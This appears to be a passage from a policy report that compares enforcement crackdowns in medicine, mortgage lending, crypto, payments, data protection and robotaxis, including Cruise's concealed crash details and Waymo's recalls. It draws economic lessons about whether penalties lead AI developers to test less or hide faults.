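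However, an AI developer has much more influence over its customers' products than DuPont had over a jaw implant. It can monitor use, fix problems after release and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A full exemption like the one Congress gave material suppliers in 1998 would remove a useful incentive to take these steps. Frontier developers are more like the scanner makers when it comes to everyday failures that customers notice.

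The biggest difference from AI is that a new drug or high-risk device needs FDA approval before it can be sold in the United States, and approval requires evidence that it is safe and effective. A company can't earn anything from the product without running trials, even if it fears what they might find, so its main chance to withhold information comes afterward, when it decides what to publish. California's SB 53 requires no such approval for a frontier model. A developer that fears the results can test less, so experience in medicine may understate how much a crackdown could reduce what AI companies know about their products.

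The approval process also gives the regulator its greatest leverage before a product reaches the market. The FDA can require companies to do further studies after approval, but Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of these are behind schedule. But a study described in RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) found that companies met the follow-up requirements for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that the FDA approved with them. Both findings could be true if many companies finish late, and Hilzenrath's count also includes devices.

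Evidence is mixed on how much regulatory approval adds to the safety of medical devices. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* found that deregulation led to more and better new devices without an increase in serious adverse events such as severe injuries. These events declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability, perhaps because the threat of lawsuits replaced approval as a safeguard. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares the United States with the European Union and finds signs that stricter American testing produced valuable information about new devices. Its model suggests that Europe would benefit from more testing. Frontier AI models are far from mature, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe might recover only a small part of the damage, so Rogers's results give little reason to rely on liability alone for the most serious risks.

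## Lenders, crypto firms and payment companies after enforcement

Large American banks, like DuPont with its implant materials, could easily do without the type of mortgage the government penalized them over in the 2010s. Most crypto companies had no other business to fall back on when a regulator sued them, and the industry spent heavily on elections.

### Banks that gave up insured mortgages

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages with down payments as low as 3.5%, mainly for first-time and lower-income buyers. Approved lenders themselves decide whether a loan qualifies for the insurance and certify that they have followed the agency's rules. If a loan broke those rules, the Justice Department treats an insurance claim on it as false under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. The penalty is three times the government's loss, plus $5,000 to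 $10,000 per claim.

The department rarely used the law against FHA lenders until it sued Deutsche Bank in 2011. *Government Litigation Risk and the Decline in Low-Income Mortgage Lending* (Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government had examined 21 of the bank's loans and found defects, and that the bank settled in 2012 for over $200 million. In all, 31 lenders paid about $5 billion.

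Lenders complained that they did not know which errors counted as serious, and that the government estimated their total liability from small samples. Suppose the government checks 20 loans and finds defects in five. If the lender has filed 1,000 claims of $100,000 each, the government infers that 250 were false, for a loss of $25 million, which it triples to $75 million. One more defective loan in the sample would add $15 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders that the bank's $614 million settlement had wiped out ten years of profit on FHA loans.

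The table shows how the market for FHA home purchase loans changed. "Nonbanks" are mortgage companies that do not take deposits, and "large" lenders are the top 5% by FHA lending in 2010. The shares are approximate.

| Type of lender | Share in 2011 | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks that the government pursued | Over 30% | Under 5% |
| Other large banks | 7% | 2% |
| Smaller banks | 17% | 17% |
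| Large nonbanks that the government pursued | 10% | 10% |
| Other large nonbanks | 16% | 16% |
| Smaller nonbanks | 23% | Just under 50% |

Large banks that the government never pursued gave up about 70% of their market share, almost as large a proportion as the banks that paid settlements. General deterrence was therefore nearly as strong as specific deterrence, as it was among paper mills, but here it drove companies out of the market.

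Banks had other reasons to cut mortgage lending after the financial crisis, including stricter capital rules. To isolate the effect of the lawsuits, Frame and colleagues compared each lender's FHA loans with its conventional mortgages, which carried no such legal risk. The large banks' FHA lending dropped by more than 75%, while their share of conventional lending fell only gradually.

Large nonbanks stayed even when the government pursued them. They specialized in mortgages and had little else to sell, while the banks were diversified and had valuable reputations to protect.

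### Who took the banks' place

Frame and colleagues studied how the withdrawal affected borrowers by comparing counties where the large banks had made many FHA loans with counties where they had made few. They estimate that FHA lending would fall by about 20% in a county that had relied entirely on large banks, relative to a county that had not relied on them at all. Few counties were close to either extreme, and a more typical difference in reliance reduced lending by about 4%. Nonbanks filled roughly 60% of the gap the banks left.

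The loans did not become safer. Borrowers' credit scores and debts hardly changed, and default rates were similar in counties that had relied on large banks and counties that had not. Loan officers in the counties that had relied on large banks were more likely to have a record of misconduct, because some of the small lenders that moved in employed more people with such records.

This is the clearest case so far of a crackdown that moved a risky business to other firms without reducing the risk. One reason may be that the government had not pursued the lenders with the worst loans, since large banks' earlier FHA loans had somewhat lower early default rates than other lenders' loans. But the lawsuits may have reduced fraud that the study could not detect, because it measured defaults, and a borrower can keep paying a loan that a lender certified dishonestly.

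Lenders also struggled to predict enforcement. In *Many Larger Lenders Cut Back on FHA Lending*, Swanson cites Jim Parrott and Laurie Goodman of the Urban Institute, a research organization, who argued that the government confused lenders by penalizing mistakes it had previously let pass and applying the rules inconsistently. In 2019 the Justice Department and the housing department agreed to enforce FHA requirements mainly through administrative proceedings instead of the False Claims Act.

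The lawsuits were part of a broader shift toward nonbanks, whose share of the US home loan market nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Online lenders grew especially fast. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) studied mortgage lawsuits alongside three other burdens on banks, including capital requirements. In the 2017 working paper, they estimate that regulation accounted for about 60% of nonbanks' growth and technology for about 30%. They also find that online lenders charged slightly more than other lenders, apparently for a more convenient product, so the effects of bank regulation were not the only reason customers moved.

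If a crackdown made one AI developer refuse certain customers, a developer with weaker safeguards might take them on. How many customers moved would depend on how easily they could switch. A small mortgage company can hire loan officers and start lending within months, while few companies can train a frontier model. But many uses of AI don't need a frontier model, and the mortgage market is a fairly good comparison for those.

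### The lawsuits against crypto exchanges

In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed with an $8 billion shortfall in customers' funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, then sued a series of crypto firms, including the exchanges Gemini and Kraken (Fortune, 2025). In June 2023 it sued the two best-known exchanges, Binance and Coinbase.

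The SEC alleged that Coinbase was running an unregistered exchange and listing tokens that were legally securities. Coinbase replied that the agency had never made the rules clear, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The case against Binance also included a charge of misleading the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2025* (2025).

The SEC changed direction within weeks of the new president taking office in January 2025. It set up a task force to write rules for crypto, joined Binance in asking the court to pause their case for 60 days, and closed an investigation of the trading company Robinhood. On February 27 it permanently dropped its case against Coinbase. The SEC (2025) said the decision did not rest on the merits of its claims. Its acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, acknowledged that for years the agency had made its views on crypto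 known mostly through lawsuits.

Companies can learn from such a reversal that it is worth waiting for a new government. A company that spent heavily to satisfy the SEC in 2023 would have been worse off by 2025 than one that fought the agency in court. The next regulator to threaten the industry will therefore probably have more trouble deterring companies, even if its legal case is stronger.

Congress had begun passing bills to help crypto by August 2025, but the industry still lacked the comprehensive law it wanted. In September 2026, *CLARITY Act Nears Senate Showdown* (Jones, 2026) said that a Senate vote on the broader Clarity Act could advance the bill or bring another setback.

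### A campaign fund as an answer to regulators

While the lawsuits were under way, the crypto industry built up Fairshake, a network of super PACs (political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). Coinbase was a major donor. By May 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had committed $47 million, and the network had raised over $100 million in all, according to Fortune (2024).

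The Fairshake network supported friendly candidates from both parties and attacked critics, often in advertisements that did not mention crypto. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* quotes a person familiar with the strategy: "if you are anti we will tear you apart." Fairshake spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections and claimed credit when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator skeptical of crypto, lost his seat.

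Such a fund works by general deterrence, though it deters lawmakers rather than companies. It does not have to defeat every critic if the others remember what happened to Brown. It is much less clear that the spending ended the SEC's lawsuits. Fairshake concentrated on Congress, while the lawsuits ended because a new president brought new leadership to the SEC. That change might have happened without the fund's help.

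Lobbying can also replace safety work. The developer in the earlier example expected to lose $19 million a year after a crackdown, so a $12 million testing program that removed the risk was worth paying for. If it could instead halve the chance of enforcement by spending $2 million a year on politics, its total expected cost would be $11.5 million, slightly less than testing. Testing would then save only another $9.5 million, so the developer would not test. Companies can share the cost of a fund like Fairshake, which makes lobbying more attractive, although each has a reason to let the others pay.

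### From crypto to AI

Investors with stakes in both industries helped carry the memory of the crypto lawsuits into AI. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, July 2024) said that regulators had used investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, and were getting permission to do the same to AI. The two investors promised to support politicians who helped technology start-ups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party.

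In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in announced funding. Other backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Ron Conway. The network's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, described it as a "counterforce" to people who wanted to slow down AI and create a patchwork of rules. Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*. Chris Lehane, who had guided much of Coinbase's political work, by then ran global affairs at OpenAI and took part in early conversations about the need for such a network.

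Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) likewise describes the donors as drawing on crypto's success in 2024. According to the tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed, the network included a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

These backers had watched a crackdown on another industry and decided to act early. When they started, the United States had barely enforced anything against frontier AI developers. Companies that no regulator has penalized can thus carry the memory of enforcement elsewhere, and they can draw a political strategy from it without learning anything about safety. Some of the donors would surely have opposed AI rules anyway, because they expected the rules to cost them money.

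A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. As in the models of racing, Anthropic may want rules that also bind its competitors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

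### The 2026 elections

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

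Shortly before the vote, Piper (2026) observed in *The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI* that Bores had gained support after the attacks began. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

Little AI money then went to close races. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent the most on a competitive seat in South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, who lost. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

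Fairshake also lost some of its power to frighten lawmakers. It reported backing the winner in 86 of its 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of these were races its candidates were likely to win anyway. Its candidates won 10 of 18 competitive races, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Brown won his bid to return to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

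Some of Leading the Future's backers had already changed their minds. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted contributing, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

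The staff's influence fits Johnson's finding that publicity improved workplace safety only where workers had power over their employers. It also suggests that copying the crypto industry's political spending has greater drawbacks for an AI developer, which depends on engineers who may care about AI risk. Crypto was an obscure issue for most voters in 2024, but by 2026 many had strong opinions about data centers and jobs. None of this shows that the money spent on politics would otherwise have gone to safety work, or that the developers will now spend more on safety.

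### Ant Group and the cost of a sudden stop

Chinese companies have much less room to oppose a regulator in public. In November 2020, Chinese authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the owner of the payment service Alipay, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Trading was due to start two days later. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, more than any previous share sale.

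Regulators also had a substantive concern, because Ant arranged consumer loans on a huge scale while banks and other partners bore nearly all the risk of default. Draft rules published the day before the halt would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, nearly $1 billion, for violations that included failures in consumer protection and anti-money-laundering controls.

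A competitor could conclude from the draft rules that it should keep more of the risk of its own loans, or from the timing of the halt that its executives should avoid criticizing officials. It could easily do both, but only keeping more of the risk would make lending safer. Silence would deprive regulators of criticism they might need, even if it protected the company.

The halt also hurt investors who had no part in Ant's lending decisions. Afterward, they had reason to demand a higher return from any Chinese technology company that might attract the government's attention, however careful it was. A higher cost of capital leaves a company with less money for everything, including safety.

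### Supervised trials and investors' confidence

Britain's financial regulator tried to reduce this kind of uncertainty before companies grew large. In 2016 it opened a regulatory sandbox, where selected companies test new financial products on a limited number of real customers under supervision. A company learns what the regulator expects while its mistakes are still small, and investors learn that the regulator has looked at the product.

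Economist Giulia Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than companies that had not entered. Their chance of raising any capital rose by about 50%. The researchers attribute this to lower regulatory costs and better information for investors. But the regulator chose which applicants to admit, so some of them might have raised more than companies outside the sandbox even without its help.

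For a company developing an unfamiliar product, the sandbox eases the problem Stern found among makers of new medical devices, who waited longer for approval when they went first. But capital raised measures investors' confidence, and investors may be confident in a profitable product that harms its customers. To learn whether sandboxes improve safety, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses or failures among customers of companies that entered a sandbox with those among customers of similar companies that did not.

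## Technology companies after GDPR, the Italian ChatGPT ban and the Cruise suspension

Researchers studying Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have mostly counted investments and products. They have seldom checked whether people came to less harm, a gap the sandbox study shares. GDPR is a law rather than a crackdown, but it gave companies that handle Europeans' personal data a new reason to fear regulators. Regulators then cracked down on individual companies in 2023, when Italy issued an order against ChatGPT and California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise.

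### Fewer investments and fewer apps after GDPR

The EU adopted GDPR in April 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. App developers had to ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* explains. They also had to let people see, correct and erase their data.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European technology companies with investment in the United States and elsewhere. After regulators could start enforcing GDPR in May 2018, European companies closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The effect was much smaller in the two years between adoption and enforcement, so investors seem to have reacted mainly once enforcement was possible. New companies, companies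 that relied on data and companies that sold to consumers lost the most.

The size of the decline is uncertain. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* gives figures from an early version of the study, which found 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal. Together, those would mean total investment fell by half, but the same version estimated that weekly investment fell by $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%.

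Comparing Europe with the United States can also exaggerate Europe's loss. If an American investor moves $10 million from a European company to an American one, the gap between the regions grows by $20 million. Jia, Jin and colleagues' follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that US investors made fewer European deals after May 2018 and that investors shifted toward companies closer to home. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect investment that moved from Europe to the United States.

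Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that half as many new ones appeared in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps GDPR drove out. If Google had been clearing out abandoned apps at the time, for example, the data would look much the same.

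These studies provide little evidence about safety because they count a harmful app's disappearance as a loss. If an app that secretly sold its users' locations left the store, it would count as lost innovation, even though its users might be better off. Janßen and colleagues explicitly leave the privacy benefits out of their conclusion. The NBER summary of their work reports that apps became less intrusive, which is the closest these studies come to a safety result. But the average app could have become less intrusive because developers redesigned their products or because intrusive apps left the store, and only redesign involves investment in safety.

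Some companies responded to GDPR by inventing things, as the scanner makers did after the radiation overdoses. Nicholas Martin and colleagues interviewed people at German start-ups for a 2019 article and found that GDPR held back some products but encouraged others, including tools that help companies comply. The interviews can't measure how much privacy technology GDPR produced overall.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

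On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages.

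In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and let them have false information about themselves corrected or erased. It also had to ask users their age straight away and plan a stronger age check. OpenAI made enough of these changes for ChatGPT to return on April 28.

OpenAI could respond quickly because it knew from the list what would satisfy the regulator. In terms of the model of vague standards, the Garante had replaced a very vague rule with a fairly clear one and had also blocked a product until the company complied. OpenAI may not have made every change that April in response to the order. It introduced a setting that let users keep their chats out of training, but Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that this came from months of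 earlier work.

Several researchers used Italy's sudden block of ChatGPT to measure how much programmers depended on it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared Italian users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, with users in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and had more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%.

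Workarounds make all of these estimates less certain. *Beyond Code* reports that Italians' searches for "VPN", a tool that can hide a user's country, rose during the ban and returned to normal afterward. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The studies measure what ChatGPT's users lost because of the order, which matters for judging whether it was worthwhile, but not whether OpenAI became more careful.

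### A fine that did not survive

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also accused the company of failing to notify it of the March 2023 data breach.

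A court in Rome suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court found that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes the fine as the only one that any authority had imposed under GDPR over the launch of a generative AI product.

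Some of the changes OpenAI made in April 2023 outlasted the fine. Two years later, it still let users keep their chats out of training. A privacy notice, an objection form and an opt-out setting cost little to maintain once a company has built them, and removing them could attract the attention of other European regulators.

The age check was weaker. At first, OpenAI only asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. It announced a system for estimating users' ages in September 2025, a few weeks after parents sued the company over their teenage son's suicide. The lawsuit is a more likely reason for that system than the Italian order, which came more than two years earlier.

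OpenAI may remember the two Italian actions very differently. The order shut it out of the Italian market overnight, and it changed its product within a month. The fine came 20 months later, and OpenAI successfully challenged it in court. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should fear a regulator that can block a product more than one that can only impose a fine. They could also conclude that they should choose carefully which European country's regulator has authority over them, but that would not make their models safer.

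### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. It then pulled over without detecting that she was trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described the crash but left out the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024).

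Cruise also met with officials the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

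On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for failing to report the crash fully. That November, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Officials agreed to defer prosecution partly because Cruise had promptly investigated itself afterward and offered to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

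General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The two federal penalties for Cruise's false reporting came to $2 million, or about 0.02% of that spending. Losing its permits and the trust of officials must have hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did.

A single case cannot show whether the cover-up destroyed Cruise. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had been honest. General Motors said it closed Cruise because the business needed too much time and money and competition was growing, and it might eventually have done so without any crash.

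### What Waymo disclosed

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was Cruise's main competitor and had good reason to study what had gone wrong. After the Cruise suspension it published more safety data, opening a website in September 2024 with regularly updated crash figures and comparisons with human drivers. The suspension may have encouraged this, but Waymo was already unusually open. In 2020 it had published an account of every collision and minor contact in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. It also had favorable results to share, and by 2026 it was advertising 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

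Waymo's recall filings are much more detailed than Cruise's first account of its crash. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) includes Waymo's chronology of a problem with how its cars behaved around school buses. In August 2025 the company changed how its cars predict the behavior of other road users. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo recorded the first such event on September 22, identified the cause in October, and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17. The filing also lists 12 traffic citations.

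Although its filing was candid, Waymo did not do everything officials wanted. On November 24, NHTSA asked in an email whether the company would stop driving when children were traveling to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The school district in Austin, Texas, had requested this after documenting 19 violations. Waymo announced a recall but kept driving at those times because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

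The fixes were not enough. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The software update could not have prevented that human error. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, since most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

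Waymo cars also drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted its own freeway driving after the April events, and again the day after seven cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco. In a statement carried by Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the company said it had notified state and federal regulators itself. It was less open with the public, and gave no details of the incidents when it suspended freeway driving in May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

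On November 5, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction area, and the next day one tried to get around police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the DMV's complaint that the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in other states too. At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the problem, and Rivers reports that Waymo still had no lasting fix.

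Regulators learned a lot about Waymo's faults, but the faults persisted. Waymo's fleet was growing during this time, so the number of incidents alone can't show whether its cars were becoming safer or more dangerous per mile.

### Punishing the fault and punishing the concealment

California treated Waymo more gently than Cruise. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets and that the DMV promised to lift the freeway ban once the company showed it had fixed the problem. Differences between the incidents could be enough to explain the gentler treatment. Nobody was hurt in Waymo's freeway incidents, while Cruise's car had seriously injured someone, and a problem that occurs only on freeways is easier to contain. Waymo's greater openness may also have helped.

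The distinction matters because a company can avoid a penalty for a fault by either preventing the fault or hiding it. Suppose a company has discovered a fault, and reporting it will lead to $10 million in penalties and lost business. If the company hides the fault and has a 1 in 4 chance of being found out, its expected loss is only $2.5 million. Reporting is cheaper only if getting caught adds a further penalty of more than $30 million. If the chance of discovery is 90%, an extra penalty of a little over $1 million is enough.

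Raising the penalty for the fault does not solve this problem. If the $10 million penalty rose to $20 million, the extra penalty for concealment would have to double too. A crackdown that punishes only faults can therefore make companies more careful to prevent accidents but also more secretive about those that happen.

Robotaxi companies are closer to the 90% case. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and a video of the Waymo car trying to get around the police spread widely online. Even Cruise's omission lasted only days. By contrast, few outsiders would know if a frontier developer found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Similarly, few outsiders knew about Meta's internal research on teenagers until a former employee made it public.

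## Whether penalties make firms hide what they know

Penalties might encourage companies to hide the faults they find. Penalties could also lead companies to stop looking, for fear of what they would find, which leaves nothing for a regulator or a former employee to uncover. In some industries, though, the threat of a penalty has led firms to report their own faults.

### From frightened readers to silent companies

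The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free speech law. Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. People who stay within the law may still lose a case, or win only after paying lawyers for years, so some keep quiet even though the law protects what they wanted to say. Schauer distinguished this from a benign chill, in which fear stops people from doing what the law is meant to prevent.

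A fine that makes an AI developer fix a dangerous product is benign, but it does harm if it also makes the developer stop running the tests that revealed the danger.

In the best-known measurement of a chilling effect, Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Views fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive. Reading these articles was legal, and nobody had been punished for it.

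Page views can't show why people stayed away, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Views fell more for sensitive topics, which supports fear as the explanation, but a change in the news that affected those topics most could also explain the difference.

Penney later proposed in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that fear of punishment is only part of the explanation, and that people in uncertain situations also conform to what they think others expect of them. Companies may do the same. If no competitor publishes a certain kind of test result, a developer's lawyers can treat withholding it as normal without estimating the risk of a penalty.

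A Wikipedia reader gives up little by skipping an article, but a company that stops studying its product may lose sales or cause an accident. Companies also find it harder to keep a secret, because many employees know it and any of them can leave. The Wikipedia study therefore makes it plausible that engineers avoid sensitive subjects when they feel watched, but it is weak evidence of what a company will decide.

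### When reporting a fault pays

A regulator can add a penalty for concealment, as the Cruise case showed, and can also reduce the penalty for faults that firms report themselves. Suppose a concealed fault costs a firm 100 in fines, lawsuits and lost customers if the regulator finds it, and the regulator finds 30% of such faults. Hiding the fault then costs 30 on average, so the firm gains by reporting only if reporting costs it less than 30.

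The discount can be small enough that firms have almost as much reason as before to avoid faults. If reporting costs 29, a firm with a fault expects to lose 29 instead of 30. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of such a scheme. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect firms that come forward, and those firms face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk.

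Regulators control only part of the cost of reporting a fault. If reporting also leads to lawsuits and lost customers that cost the firm 20, the firm will report only if the fine is below 10. If those other costs exceed 30, the firm stays silent even when the regulator promises no fine.

The memory of a crackdown can make firms more or less willing to report faults. If it convinces them that the regulator now finds 60% of concealed faults, they will report a fault whenever reporting one costs less than 60. If it convinces them that the regulator punishes reported faults as severely as concealed ones, they will report only the faults they are certain the regulator would find anyway.

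Forgetting past crackdowns can also lead firms to hide faults. Suppose reporting a fault always costs 25. Firms that think the chance of discovery is 60% will report, but they will stop once enough years without a crackdown have lowered their estimate below 25%.

### The incentive not to test

All of this assumes the firm knows about its fault. In the 1990s the brewer Coors audited its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own findings. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports that the state would never have known about the emissions without the audit.

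A regulator can't easily replace a firm's own audits. Pfaff and colleagues mention that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at just four facilities in Texas. They write that a firm might prefer not to find out whether a pollution filter is broken, because the regulator could learn of the discovery through an angry employee, a subpoena or an anonymous envelope. The filter might then keep leaking even if it would be cheap to repair.

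A duty to disclose can have the same effect without any fines. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that decide whether to learn about the risks of their products. Mandatory disclosure helps customers if firms' knowledge stays the same, but firms learn more when they are allowed to keep bad news to themselves.

In a simple example, half of all products are safe and half are risky, and only a test can show which is which. Customers can't see whether a firm has run a test. The table shows what a product earns.

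| What customers know | Firms must disclose results | Firms may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The product is safe | $40 million | $40 million |
| The product is risky | $10 million | Firms do not reveal this |
| Nothing | $25 million | $20 million |

When firms must disclose their test results, a firm that tests earns $40 million or $10 million with equal probability. The average is $25 million, which a firm can earn without testing, so no firm will pay for a test.

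When firms may stay silent, customers don't know whether a silent firm skipped the test or disliked the result, so they pay a price between what they would pay in each case. A firm that tests now earns $40 million half the time and $20 million otherwise, for an average of $30 million. It would earn $20 million without testing, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than $10 million. The $20 million figure holds if half of all firms can test for less than that. Firms then show customers that a quarter of all products are safe and hide that another quarter are risky.

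The example exaggerates the problem because its test serves only to impress customers. AI developers also test to fix their models, so they have a reason to test even if they must publish the results. A rule that required firms to run tests as well as disclose the results would stop them from staying ignorant by not testing, though they could still choose tests that were unlikely to find much.

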